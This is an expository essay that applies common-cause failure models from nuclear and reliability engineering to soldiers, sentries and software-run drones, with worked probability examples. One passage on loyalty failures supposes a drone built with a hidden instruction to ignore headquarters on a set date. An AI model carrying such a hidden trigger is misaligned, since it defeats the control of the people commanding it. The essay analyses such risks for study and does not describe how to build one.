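# Common-Cause Failure Models Applied to Human and Software-Driven Armed Forces

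## Why it matters whether members of a force fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more parts of a system fail for the same reason. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often machines and plants break down, have studied such failures since the 1970s, with the nuclear industry in the lead. They care about these failures because of their effect on redundancy, the practice of installing more parts than a task needs so that the others can cover for one that breaks. Redundancy works well when parts break one at a time, but it does very little when one cause breaks them all.

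Armed forces depend on redundancy as much as power stations do. A commander posts more sentries than it takes to notice an intruder, and a government counts on having enough loyal soldiers even if a few are disloyal. When drones or robots running the same software take over some of this work, it matters whether people and software differ in how many fail at once. Engineers have models for that question, but they built them for parts such as pumps, valves and sensors, and hardly anyone has applied them to armies. Applying them means treating a soldier as a part with some probability of failing when needed. That is a bigger assumption than it looks, because soldiers, unlike valves, talk to each other.

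### A hundred sentries

Suppose 100 sentries guard a wall and each falls asleep on 1% of nights. On average, one sentry is asleep each night (100 × 0.01 = 1). This average is the same whether or not the sentries tend to fall asleep on the same nights, so it doesn't measure the risk that the whole wall goes unwatched.

If the lapses are independent, learning that one sentry is asleep does not change the chance that another is. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the chance that all 100 sleep on the same night is 0.01^100, or 10^-200, which is effectively zero. Ten or more would be asleep at once on only about one night in 13 million, or about once in 36,000 years. On a typical night, either nobody is asleep (37% of nights) or one sentry is (another 37%).

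Now suppose that the sentries all eat from one pot of stew, that the stew knocks them all out on 1% of nights, and that they never fall asleep otherwise. Each sentry still fails on 1% of nights, and the average is still one failure a night. But the sentries now all fail on the same nights, which leaves the fort defenceless three or four nights a year.

Which arrangement is worse depends on how the harm varies with the number of sentries asleep. If a single waking sentry can raise the alarm, the fort is safe when sentries fail independently and unsafe when they eat from the shared pot. If each sentry alone covers a stretch of wall and intruders will find any gap, the shared pot is safer, because it leaves no gap on 99% of nights, compared with only 37% under independence. If the harm is proportional to the number asleep, the two arrangements are equally bad on average. Relying on redundancy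 means assuming the single-alarm case, or something near it, where the force can lose some of its members and still do the job.

Real groups fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lectures on risk assessment, Rausand uses the term positive dependence when one item's failure raises the probability that another has failed too, so that the chance of both failing is greater than the product of their separate chances. Even slight dependence can make joint failure much more likely. If only one in a hundred of each sentry's lapses came from the stew (a beta factor of 0.01, in engineering terms), all 100 would be asleep about one night in 10,000, compared with a probability of 10^-200 if their lapses were independent.

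### Three engines and no seals

On May 5, 1983, a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet left Miami for the Bahamas with 172 people on board. According to the *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) by the NTSB, the US board that investigates air accidents, the oil pressure in one engine dropped, so the crew shut that engine down and turned back. Then the gauges for all three engines showed no oil, and the crew concluded that the gauges were broken. The captain later put the odds of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions I would think". Within about ten minutes the other two engines had stopped, and the aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 before the crew restarted the first engine. It landed on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

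The captain's arithmetic was fine for independent engines. Eastern estimated that its mechanics had changed more than 100,000 of the part at fault since late 1981, and the airline had recorded 12 earlier incidents of oil leaking because of it. Treat that as a chance of 12 in 100,000 per engine, multiply it out for three engines, and the answer is about one in 580 billion. (The true rate of bad installations was surely higher, because some would have gone unnoticed.)

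But the engines weren't independent. The part was a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil, and it needs two rubber rings to seal it. The night before the flight, a mechanic went to fetch three plugs from the cabinet in the foreman's office, where they had always come with the rings on. The cabinet was empty, so for the first time he drew three from the stock room. These came without rings, in sealed bags tagged as serviceable. He fitted two of them and a colleague fitted the third. Neither checked for rings, and both took the tag to mean the part was ready to install. They ran each engine on its starter for about ten seconds, saw no leak, and signed off the work.

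Engineers divide a shared cause like this into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the most basic reason that an item failed, which if corrected would stop it from failing that way again. The coupling factor is whatever made several items susceptible to the same root cause. On Flight 855, the root cause was that mechanics fitted plugs without rings, which the NTSB traced back to lax supervisors and to managers who had not taken the earlier incidents seriously enough. The coupling factors were the common source of parts, the common work habit and the decision to service all three engines on one night. If Eastern had spread the work over three nights with a flight in between, the mechanics might have been just as likely to forget the rings, but the first mistake would probably have disabled only one engine and given a warning about the others.

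Rausand writes that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, and his list includes design, software, staff, procedures and location. A military unit shares most of these because of how it is organized. A report on the risk models of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses the term "common cause component group" for components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause and are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A platoon fits that description about as well as a bank of pumps does.

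### What counts as a failure

Here, a member is any unit of a force that can fail, such as a soldier, guard, drone or robot. A demand is any occasion on which members have to act, such as an order, an alarm or an attack. A common-cause failure in a force is the failure of two or more members on the same demand from one shared cause.

After almost five decades of analysis, there is still no generally accepted definition of common-cause failure, according to Rausand and Lundteigen in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The nuclear industry's definition covers any two or more components that are in a failed state at about the same time because of a shared cause. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety electronics, also requires that the whole system fail as a result. If bad stew puts five of 100 sentries to sleep and the other 95 hold the wall, that is a common-cause failure under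 the nuclear definition but not under IEC 61508. The broader nuclear definition suits a force better because most of the failures anyone gets to observe are partial.

Tying failures to a demand also accounts for failures that share a cause but happen at different times. In Rausand's example, a room becomes humid and all its gas detectors become more likely to fail, but they may fail a long time apart. Similarly, if a battalion's radios corrode one by one over a wet winter, the relevant count is how many are out of action when the attack comes.

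Members can fail in two ways. A member commits an error when it tries to do its assigned task but does it wrongly or not at all, like a sentry who falls asleep or shoots at a friendly patrol. A loyalty failure occurs when a member knowingly, or by design, acts against the authority it is supposed to serve. "By design" covers machines, such as a drone that has no concept of treason but was built with a hidden instruction to ignore headquarters on a certain date. The distinction matters when calculating the chance that members fail together, because conspirators can choose when to act, unlike sentries who fall asleep. Extra members are a fairly good defence against scattered errors but a more doubtful one against disloyalty, and the political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra guards at a nuclear site can make it less secure.

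Whether a loyalty failure is bad depends on who judges it. Soldiers who refuse an unlawful order to fire on a crowd fail their commander but serve the public. Suppose each of 100 guards has a 1% chance of refusing such an order. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one refuses. If they all decide as one, that chance falls to 1%, and in the other 99% of cases the commander gets complete obedience. So people who fear a mutiny and people who fear a massacre can both have reason to worry about correlated decisions.

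### People one by one, copies all at once?

The usual view is that people fail one by one and copies of a program fail together. Paul Scharre gave an early and careful statement of it in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argued that a flaw in one system is likely to exist in every identical system, so a military has to consider the damage that all its weapons of one type could do if they failed at the same time. He called people "idiosyncratic" because different people in the same situation may come to very different conclusions. He therefore thought it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake.

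CNAS allowed that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control and still be more dangerous, because many weapons could fail together. A December 2025 article in Small Wars Journal makes the same contrast. It attributes an American Patriot missile battery's shooting down of a British Tornado jet in 2003 to a fault in that single battery's identification system. The article warns that a comparable fault today would be present in every node running the same AI model.

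Soldiers may also fail together, because they go through the same training, share grievances about pay and leave, and receive the same orders, often in the same minute. The two Eastern mechanics worked on separate engines but made the same mistake for the same reason. The problem went beyond those two. The general foreman of the night shift could not name one mechanic who routinely replaced the rings, although Eastern's written procedure required it.

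The phrase "precisely the same mistake" also sets too strict a condition. A wall is as unguarded when half the sentries are asleep and the other half have run away as it is when all of them are asleep. The outcome depends on how many people fail on one demand, and thousands can fail on the same day in different ways.

Copies of a program do not always fail together, even when they share a flaw. CNAS reported that eight F-22 fighters, on the type's first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the international date line. Any F-22 that stayed at home with the same software had the same flaw, but nothing triggered it. A shared flaw causes a joint failure only among the copies that meet the trigger on the same demand, and the number that do varies between fleets.

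In practice, human and software-driven forces overlap. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes AI as playing an increasing role in US operations, with the Maven targeting software speeding up strikes in Iran, but doubts that the American military can soon bring AI into physical autonomous systems at a transformative scale. For now, much of the software supplies information that people then act on. A hundred officers who take their targets from one program therefore share a coupling factor they did not have before, even though the officers are still human.

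### Three sources of joint failure

One reason members fail together is a *shared situation*, in which they all face the same hard circumstances. Fog can hide an attacker from every sentry on a wall, even if they trained differently, and jamming can cut off every radio-controlled drone in a valley, even if different people wrote their software. The members themselves may have no faults, and replacing half of them with a different type may not help much.

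With a *shared disposition*, the problem is inside the members, who have the same flaw or the same sympathy. Examples are the date-line bug in the F-22s and the grievance over pay shared by officers of the American Continental Army in March 1783, as the War of Independence was ending. Diversity does help in such cases if the members differ in the respect that matters.

Members of a force can fail together through *mutual influence*, in which they react to one another. Officers' private grievances don't amount to a mutiny, but officers can influence one another to act on them. *Collections* (2025), a historian's essay on American civil-military relations, describes two anonymous letters that circulated in George Washington's camp. One called an unauthorised meeting for the next day, and the other threatened that the army would refuse to disband unless Congress met its demands. Washington moved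 quickly to counter this influence among his officers. On the morning of the planned meeting, he issued orders objecting to it and called a regular one for four days later. Machines can also influence one another. Defense One (2015) compared the possibility of autonomous weapons killing their own side en masse with the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other's orders and US share prices plunged within minutes.

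Engineers tend to treat mutual influence separately from common-cause failure. A well-known definition from 1980, which Rausand and Lundteigen consider perhaps the most comprehensive, excludes cascading failures, in which one part breaks, its load shifts to neighbouring parts, and they break in turn. Under that definition, only a shared situation or a shared disposition produces a common-cause failure, although mutual influence can also leave a wall unguarded. The distinction works well for valves, but applied to soldiers it would exclude panic, as well as cases in which some sentries desert and the rest collapse from standing double watches.

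Shared dispositions, shared situations and mutual influence can be hard to tell apart from the outside. *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026) reports that freezers failed within days of each other at six or more grocery stores on US military bases in late August 2026. Investigators suspect an attack because someone appeared to have altered the controls overnight in one reported case, and cyberattacks had recently hit the refrigeration of hundreds of French supermarkets. A weakness common to all the controllers, which an intruder could exploit, would be a shared disposition. A spell of hot weather would be a shared situation. A fault that spread from one connected system to the next would be mutual influence. Any of these could explain the failures, and so could unrelated breakdowns, if freezers fail often enough. By late October officials had not publicly established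 a cause.

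## The beta factor and the models that followed it

In a real group of sentries, some lapses are independent and others come from a shared cause. The beta-factor model, the most widely used model of common-cause failure, divides all failures between those two kinds. Karl Fleming of General Atomics, a nuclear engineering company in San Diego, devised it for reactor safety systems. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) dates his report on it to 1974, but *Exploring a Bayesian Approach for Structural Modelling of Common Cause Failures* (Zitrou, 2006) dates it to 1975.

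Suppose a member fails on a given demand with probability p. A fraction β of that probability comes from causes that fail the whole group at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect that member alone:

p = βp + (1 − β)p

Take two sentries with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The shared cause strikes with probability 0.001, and each sentry also nods off separately with probability 0.009. Both are asleep if the shared cause strikes or if both happen to nod off on the same night, so the probability is very nearly

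βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

If all lapses were independent, the probability of joint failure would be 0.0001. A shared cause behind one lapse in ten therefore makes joint failure about 11 times as likely.

A third sentry hardly helps. The chance that all three sleep is 0.001 + 0.009³, or 0.0010007, which is 7% lower than with two. If the sentries failed independently, the third would cut the risk by 99%. However many sentries the commander adds, the risk never falls below βp, which is 0.001 here. He would do better to keep two sentries and remove the shared cause, which would lower the risk to about 0.0001.

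Statisticians more often describe such a pair by its correlation, ρ, which is 0 when the two fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. When p is small, ρ and β are nearly equal in this model (here ρ is 0.099).

With good records, β is easy to estimate. Zitrou's formula divides the number of a member's failures that came from a shared cause by its total number of failures. If a sentry has fallen asleep on duty on 50 nights, and on five of those nights a shared cause put everybody to sleep, the estimate is 5/50, or 0.1. The model needs only this one extra number for a group of any size, which helps explain its popularity. A 2023 review by Govardhan Rao and others found 20 versions of the model.

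Rausand points out that lowering β in the beta-factor model automatically raises the independent part, (1 − β)p, because analysts usually hold p fixed. If separate kitchens cut β from 0.1 to 0.05, the calculated rate at which each sentry falls asleep independently rises from 0.9% to 0.95% of nights, even though separate kitchens would not make anyone sleepier. Analysts can correct for this by lowering p as well, but Rausand says they often forget. The C-factor model, a variant from 1984, avoids the problem by defining shared failures as a fraction of the independent ones, so that removing a shared cause lowers the total.

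### When only part of the group fails

The bigger limitation is that the beta-factor model allows a single cause to fail either one member or all of them, so it cannot represent a bad stew that puts 40 of 100 sentries to sleep.

Suppose that four sentries guard a gate for 5,000 nights and that somebody records every lapse and its cause. The sentries fall asleep 200 times, which is 1% of the 20,000 sentry-nights. In 180 of these lapses, the cause affected only one sentry. A shared cause put two sentries to sleep on five nights, three on two nights, and all four on one night. Shared causes therefore produced 20 of the 200 lapses (5 × 2 + 2 × 3 + 1 × 4), and β is again 0.1. But the beta-factor model can only treat those 20 lapses as five nights on which all four sentries slept, when the record has only one such night.

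The multiple Greek letter model, from 1983, fixes this by adding a parameter for each further member. β becomes the chance that the cause of one member's failure also reached at least one other member. γ is the chance that a cause that reached at least one other reached at least two others, and δ is the chance that a cause that reached at least two others reached all three. In the sentries' record, 20 of the 200 lapses were shared, 10 of those 20 came from events involving three or four sentries, and 4 of those 10 came from the night when all four slept. So β = 0.1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. The probability that one cause puts all four to sleep is βγδp = 0.0002, or one night in 5,000, which matches the record.

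The alpha-factor model, from 1987, carries the same information but counts events instead of members. If n_k is the number of failure events in which exactly k members failed from one cause, then

α_k = n_k / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_m)

for a group of m members. The sentries had 180 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 188 events, so α_1 = 0.957, α_2 = 0.027, α_3 = 0.011 and α_4 = 0.005.

To turn these shares back into probabilities, an analyst needs the average number of members that fail per event, α_t = α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3 + 4α_4. Here it is 200/188, or 1.064. Four sentries with p = 0.01 produce 0.04 lapses a night on average, so events happen on 0.04/1.064 = 3.76% of nights. Multiplying by α_4 gives 0.0002 again. Ma, Knudsen and colleagues (2021), in *Feasibility Study of Developing Alternative Common-Cause Failure Model for Event Assessment*, give the general formula, in which the probability that a particular set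 of k members fails from one cause is

Q_k = k / C(m−1, k−1) × (α_k / α_t) × p

where C(m−1, k−1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 members from the rest of the group.

Even if the two models agree, Marshall, Rasmuson and Mosleh (1998), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimations*, prefer alpha factors because they have a firm basis in statistical sampling and come with defensible uncertainty ranges. An analyst using the Greek letters may be tempted to treat each failed member as a separate piece of evidence. For example, four sentries who slept because of the same pot of stew should count as one observation.

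The table shows how many nights out of 5,000 each model predicts will have exactly two, three or four sentries asleep. These counts include nights when separate causes happen to coincide.

| Sentries asleep | Independent failures | Beta-factor model | Alpha-factor model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 2.9 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| Three | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.1 |
| Four | 0.00005 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

All three columns have the same p, and the last two also have the same β. Zitrou calls the beta-factor model conservative, because it assumes that every common-cause failure takes out the whole group, and notes that analysts often use it as a crude cut-off. The model is conservative if one sentry awake is enough to keep the gate safe, since it then overstates the danger fivefold. If the gate needs three sentries awake, however, the model understates the danger, predicting about 7 bad nights where the alpha-factor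 model predicts about 10. Many military tasks resemble this second case, because a unit can become useless long before its last member has failed.

### Shocks

The binomial failure rate model describes how a partial failure might happen. Occasionally a shock hits the whole group, and each member then fails with the same probability, r, independently of the others. The number of members that fail in a shock therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin.

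Suppose that 15 of the 5,000 nights are bitterly cold, and that each of the four sentries has a 37.5% chance of falling asleep on those nights. On average, two sentries will fall asleep on about five of the cold nights and three on about two, as in the record. All four will fall asleep on only 0.3 nights, compared with one in the record. A single night is weak evidence against the model, but engineers have seen this kind of shortfall often enough to add a second type of shock, a lethal shock, which always makes every member fail.

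On another five or six of the cold nights only one sentry falls asleep, and on about two nobody does. Anyone reading the record would take the first group for individual lapses and would not know about the second. Rausand notes that some analysts count such cases as common-cause events even though the shared cause failed one item or none, and that others object. The shock model has to include them because they help determine r.

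This may be the most natural of the models for an armed force. An artillery barrage or an unlawful order reaches everybody, and some people break or refuse while others don't. The number of parameters also stays the same as the group grows. A battalion of 800 would need 800 alpha factors, nearly all of them for numbers of people that nobody has ever seen fail together, but this model would still need only one r. Large groups raise other problems, which the next section covers.

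### What changes when the members are soldiers

Rausand lists symmetry assumptions that many of these models share. Every member has the same probability of failing, every set of k members is equally likely to be the set that fails, and removing some members does not affect the others. Four identical pumps in one room come close to meeting these assumptions. In a platoon, two cousins from one village may be much more likely to desert together than two strangers, and if half the guard goes sick, the other half stands double watches.

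The models also leave out failures that make other failures less likely. Rausand's example is a pair of machines that shake each other, so that when one breaks down the other runs more smoothly. A sentry who sees his neighbour asleep may try harder to stay awake, and no value of β can represent that. The basic shock model also cannot represent panic, because it treats members' failures within a shock as independent of each other.

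A probability of failure per demand is also most useful when the timing of the demand does not depend on the members' state. Alarms usually meet this condition, so the models fit errors fairly well. Conspirators choose when to act, so an average over ordinary nights will badly understate the risk they pose.

### Choosing β without data

Most systems have too few recorded failures to estimate β from data, so the safety standard IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating it in an annex to Part 6. As Rausand describes it, the checklist has about 40 yes-or-no questions, each with two scores, X and Y. The analyst adds up the scores for every question answered "yes" and looks up β in a table. The more precautions the system has, the higher the total and the lower the β. β ranges from 0.5% to 5% for logic units, which process signals, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices that carry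 out the final action, such as valves.

The questions cover physical separation, diversity of design and of maintenance staff, complexity, use of past failure data, procedures, training, control of the environment, and testing under harsh conditions. A military version could include questions about whether the sentries eat from different kitchens, whether different instructors trained them, and whether a single order, genuine or forged, could reach them all. Such a list would be a sensible way to look for coupling factors. But the standard's scores are based on engineers' judgement about electronic equipment. Anyone who used them to calculate a β for soldiers would be assuming, for example, that a separate kitchen protects people about as well as a separate cable duct protects sensors, which nobody has checked.

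The upper limit is also a problem, because no set of answers can give a β above 10%, even for a group of drones that run the same program and always meet the same conditions, whose true β might be far higher. Govardhan Rao and his co-authors say the standard's method is for hardware failures, so it isn't a way to score shared code. Software has its own beta factors, which belong with the evidence on copies and versions of programs. The edition of the standard they cite dates from 2010, and anyone scoring a real system should confirm that it is still in force.

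Other industries have their own checklists. The British nuclear industry scores eight factors, including safety culture and how well people understand the system, and adds the weighted scores. Rausand objects that common-cause failures are so rare that it is hard to show statistically that the factors matter as assumed, and that it is not obvious that their effects simply add. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives beta factors and checklists for specific types of equipment, based on operating experience in the petroleum industry.

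According to Govardhan Rao and his co-authors, companies usually start from the IEC 61508 method and switch to data when they have some. One motive is cost, because a less pessimistic estimate means fewer safety requirements to meet. A defence ministry that wanted to buy a large fleet of identical drones would have a similar reason to prefer a low β.

### Measured values from nuclear plants

The best measurements come from American nuclear power stations, where analysts have collected data on common-cause failures since 1980. Marshall and colleagues published the first estimates, and *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) covers 2006 to 2020. For that period, the database has about 340 independent failures of electric pumps to start and four common-cause events. For a group of four pumps, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate α_1 = 0.989, α_2 = 0.0059, α_3 = 0.0030 and α_4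 = 0.0021. So about one failure event in 90 involves more than one pump, and about one in 480 involves all four.

If four sentries had the same alpha factors and p = 0.01, one cause would put them all to sleep about one night in 12,000. If they fell asleep independently, all four would be asleep one night in 100 million. There is no reason, though, to expect sentries to have the same alpha factors as pumps.

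Four events are too few for a precise estimate of α_4. Its 90% uncertainty range runs from about 0.00006 to 0.007, a factor of 120, and would be wider without the prior, a starting estimate drawn from other equipment. Counting the events also takes judgement, since a pump may be worn but still turning. Ma and Kvarfordt give an example in which three components deteriorated without failing outright. An analyst might record that event as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double and 0.01 of a triple. Someone keeping records on sentries would similarly have to decide how to count a drowsy one.

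The Greek letters in the same tables are β = 0.0109, γ = 0.465 and δ = 0.408. This β is the sum of α_2, α_3 and α_4, so it is a share of events. That conversion suits pumps that technicians test in turn. An alarm calls on all four sentries at once, so an event that fails four members has to count four times. Counting this way with the same alpha factors gives a β of 0.028, more than twice the printed value. Anyone applying a published β to a force therefore needs to know which counting method it uses.

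Pumps are at the low end of the range. Travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water, have the highest values in the tables. When extreme conditions clog a screen in a group of two, the chance that the other clogs too is about 15% (α_2 = 0.153), compared with about 1% for a pair of pumps that fail to start. Both screens stand in the same water, so a storm can carry weed to both.

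Between 1997 and 2020 the database recorded 405 common-cause events. Only 69 were complete, meaning that every component in the group failed fully, at the same time and from a clearly shared cause. Five in six were partial in some way. So even among identical machines in one building, the all-or-nothing failure of the beta-factor model is the exception. Design faults were the most common cause overall, but among complete events, environmental causes were slightly more common than human or design causes.

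### One β for many causes

An average over all causes can mislead someone who already knows what went wrong. The American nuclear industry raised this objection with its regulator. If heat had disabled a pump, plant owners argued, why should the regulator estimate the risk to the other pumps from figures that included bad maintenance? The causal alpha-factor model answers the objection by calculating a separate set of alpha factors for each type of cause:

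α_k,i = n_k,i / n_t,i

Here n_k,i is the number of events in which cause i failed exactly k members, and n_t,i is the total number of failure events from cause i. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives values of α_2 for pairs of pumps that fail to start. The value is 0.0107 overall, 0.0152 for design causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0347 for environmental causes.

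Three of the five types of cause can be above the average because the average is weighted by how many failures each type produces. The other two types, internal faults such as wear and a category for everything else, lower it. A worn-out bearing usually affects only one pump, but heat or dirty water reaches both, so a failure with an environmental cause is more than three times as likely as the average failure to be a double failure.

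The gap varies by type of equipment, from none at all to an environmental value 16 times as high as the overall one. Ma and colleagues nevertheless recommend against using the causal values for now. To get enough events for each cause, analysts had to pool dissimilar equipment, and the database's categories often don't match the faults that inspectors find. They prefer figures specific to each type of component, which also differ widely. Splitting the data by cause or by component makes each estimate more relevant but bases it on fewer events.

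The value for human causes covers mistakes by technicians and operators that disabled pumps, similar to the missing O-rings on Flight 855. It does not measure how often two people fail together, so it can't be used as an estimate for guards or soldiers.

The arithmetic of the average does carry over to a force. A single β for a garrison would average head colds, which mostly stay with one or two people, with rumours about unpaid wages, which reach everybody. A commander who finds one guard missing from his post learns little about the others until he knows why. The average also changes when the mix of causes changes, even if each cause spreads as before. If environmental causes came to account for all the pump failures, α_2 would rise from about 0.011 to about 0.035 without any change to the pumps. A β measured in peacetime, when most failures have individual causes such as illness and oversleeping,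 could be far too low for a war in which the main causes are bombardment, jamming and orders that nobody wants to obey.

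## The distribution of losses in a force of thousands

Most of the nuclear estimates describe groups of two or four pumps. A brigade has several thousand soldiers, and in a group that size the share who fail independently varies little. If 1,000 members each fail independently on 1% of demands, about 10 fail each time and hardly ever more than 20. If 200 fail at once, the cause is almost certainly something they share. The chance of a large loss therefore depends mostly on how likely bad shared conditions are.

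The closest precedent in reliability engineering is a report on nuclear weapons for Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. *Techniques to Evaluate the Importance of Common Cause Degradation on Reliability* (Darby, 2011) considers stockpiles of 100 to 5,000 weapons that age together. If each of 1,000 weapons has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that 130 or more fail is 0.0013. If one cause accounts for the whole 10% and reaches every weapon, that chance rises to 0.1, because either all 1,000 fail or none do.

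Darby also covered causes that reach only part of the stockpile. Suppose k of m weapons share a defect that disables all k with probability c, and every weapon can also fail separately with probability q. Then

P(j or more fail) = c × P(at least j − k of the other m − k fail) + (1 − c) × P(at least j of all m fail)

where the probabilities on the right are for independent failures. In one example, 200 of 1,000 weapons share the defect, c is 0.1 and q is 0.05. The average weapon then fails about 7% of the time, which is better than the 10% that Darby takes as the acceptable limit. But the chance of 130 or more failures is 10%, nearly 80 times the figure for independent weapons that only just meet the limit.

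Darby's quick test is that a shared defect should not affect a larger fraction of the stockpile than is allowed to fail. By that test, a drone fleet that can tolerate losing up to 10% of its aircraft should not run any one software version on more than 10% of them. Applying this rule to software assumes that different versions do not fail together, which would need separate evidence.

### Pairwise correlation and effective number

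Few causes disable one clearly defined part of a force and leave the rest unaffected. The best-developed mathematics for the general case comes from banking, where a bank's thousands of borrowers seldom default but tend to default together in a recession. Applying this mathematics to a force assumes that its members are interchangeable and that each one either fails or doesn't on a given demand.

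Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, give the correlation between two failures as

ρ = (p₂ − p²) / (p − p²)

where p is the chance that one member fails and p₂ is the chance that two particular members both do. With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, p₂ is 0.00109, compared with 0.0001 under independence. Learning that one member has failed raises the chance that another has from 1% to 10.9%.

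Correlation makes the total less predictable. The effective number is the number of independent members whose average would vary as much as that of N correlated ones:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 members with ρ = 0.1, the effective number is 9.9. For a million members it is still just under 10, because it cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation too weak to notice between two people matters at this scale. With ρ = 0.01, one member's failure raises another's chance of failing only from 1% to 2%, but the effective number for 1,000 members is 91.

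The effective number describes ordinary variation in losses but predicts disasters poorly. If 10 independent members each fail 1% of the time, more than half of them fail together about once in 5 billion demands. A force of 1,000 with an effective number of 10 can be hundreds of thousands of times more likely to lose more than half its members than the 10 are, or it can be less likely. The effective number is the same in both cases, so estimating the chance of such a loss requires a model of the whole distribution.

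### Two models for large groups

The beta-binomial model starts from the idea that some days are worse than others. Each demand comes with its own failure probability, and on that demand the members fail independently with that probability. The daily probability follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The chance that exactly k of N members fail is

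P(k) = C(N, k) × B(a + k, b + N − k) / B(a, b)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k members from N, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can calculate. *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) gives an equivalent formula that uses only multiplication and division. The parameters are easy to set, because p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1). For p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91.

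With those values, 65% of demands produce no failures in a force of 1,000, and the failures are concentrated in the other 35%. If an inspector checks members one at a time and the first has failed, the chance that the second has also failed is 10.9%. The chance rises to 19% for the third member if the first two have failed, and to 53% for the next member after ten failures in a row, because each failure makes it more likely that the demand is one on which many members fail.

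Reliability engineers also have a version of this model. Zitrou describes Per Hokstad's 1988 random probability shock model, in which the number of parts a shock disables follows a beta-binomial distribution. The model falls between the beta-factor and binomial failure rate models because its shocks vary in severity.

The one-factor threshold model describes why a member fails. Every member has a hidden margin of safety, which depends partly on a shock that everybody shares and partly on a private one:

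X_i = √h × Y + √(1 − h) × Z_i

Y is the shared shock, such as the weather or the state of the payroll. Z_i is private to member i, who may have a cold or a bad radio. Both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and h, between 0 and 1, sets how much the shared part counts. A member fails when X_i falls below Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. Once Y has taken some value y, members fail independently with probability

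p(y) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √h × y) / √(1 − h))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, showed that in a very large group the fraction that fails settles at p(y), so that

P(more than a fraction x fail) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − h) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √h)

The hidden correlation h differs from the correlation between failures, ρ, and confusing them can give a badly wrong answer. To get ρ = 0.1 with p = 0.01, h has to be about 0.46. Then about 0.1% of members fail on a typical day, 9% when the shared shock is two standard deviations worse than average, and 34% when it is three standard deviations worse.

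Nuclear engineers have used much the same model, expressed in terms of load and strength, since 1977. *Extended Common Load Model* (Mankamo, 2017) describes a demand as a load on all the components at once, with each component failing if its strength is below the load. For soldiers, a bombardment is a fairly literal load, but "strength" is vaguer because it combines courage, sleep and training in one number.

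### The same correlation with different tails

All these models can have the same average and pairwise correlation, so a researcher could not choose between them by measuring only those two quantities. The table compares the models for a force of 1,000 members with p = 0.01 and ρ close to 0.1. It gives the number of demands in 100,000 on which the force loses more than a given number of members.

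| Members lost | Beta-factor model | Threshold model | Beta-binomial model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| More than 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| More than 200 | 100 | 580 | 590 |
| More than 500 | 100 | 29 | 5 |

Under the beta-factor model (with β = 0.1), the chance of losing more than half the force is 1 in 1,000. Under the beta-binomial model it is about 5 in 100,000, which is 20 times lower. However, the chance of losing more than 50 members is 60 times higher under the beta-binomial model. In the beta-factor model, about nine members fail on almost every demand, and the whole force fails once in 1,000 demands. The beta-binomial model spreads the shared failures over many demands with moderate losses. This second pattern is more dangerous for a unit that stops working after losing 10% of its people.

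The range of possible outcomes is wider than these models show. Two other cases have the same average and correlation. In the first, something gives every member an 11% chance of failing on 9% of demands, and nobody fails on the rest. The force then practically never loses half its members. In the second, just over half the force fails on 4 demands in 1,000, and about eight members fail on each of the others. The same average and correlation can therefore give anything from almost no chance of losing half the force to a chance of about 1 in 240. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) applies this approach to loans, describing every possible joint model for interchangeable borrowers and measuring how much the choice among them changes the loss.

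This is because a pairwise correlation describes only two members at a time. In both the beta-factor and beta-binomial models, one failure raises the chance of a second to about 11%. After two failures, the chance of a third is 19% in the beta-binomial model and 93% in the beta-factor model, because in the latter two failures nearly always result from the shared cause.

Simple models have not fitted real data well. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, by Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, derives a distribution of joint defaults from the prices of credit insurance on 50 Japanese companies in August 2005. These prices reflect what traders feared, not how many companies actually defaulted. The paper compares the distribution with a threshold model, a beta-binomial model and a third model, all set to the same average (1.65%) and correlation (6.55%),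 and none of them fits. In the distribution derived from prices, the first few defaults make further ones much more likely, but after about five the chance of another levels off at around 35%. Mori and his colleagues suggest that an uneven network of ties between companies might explain this. An army has uneven ties too, and a panic could run through one company of soldiers and stop there.

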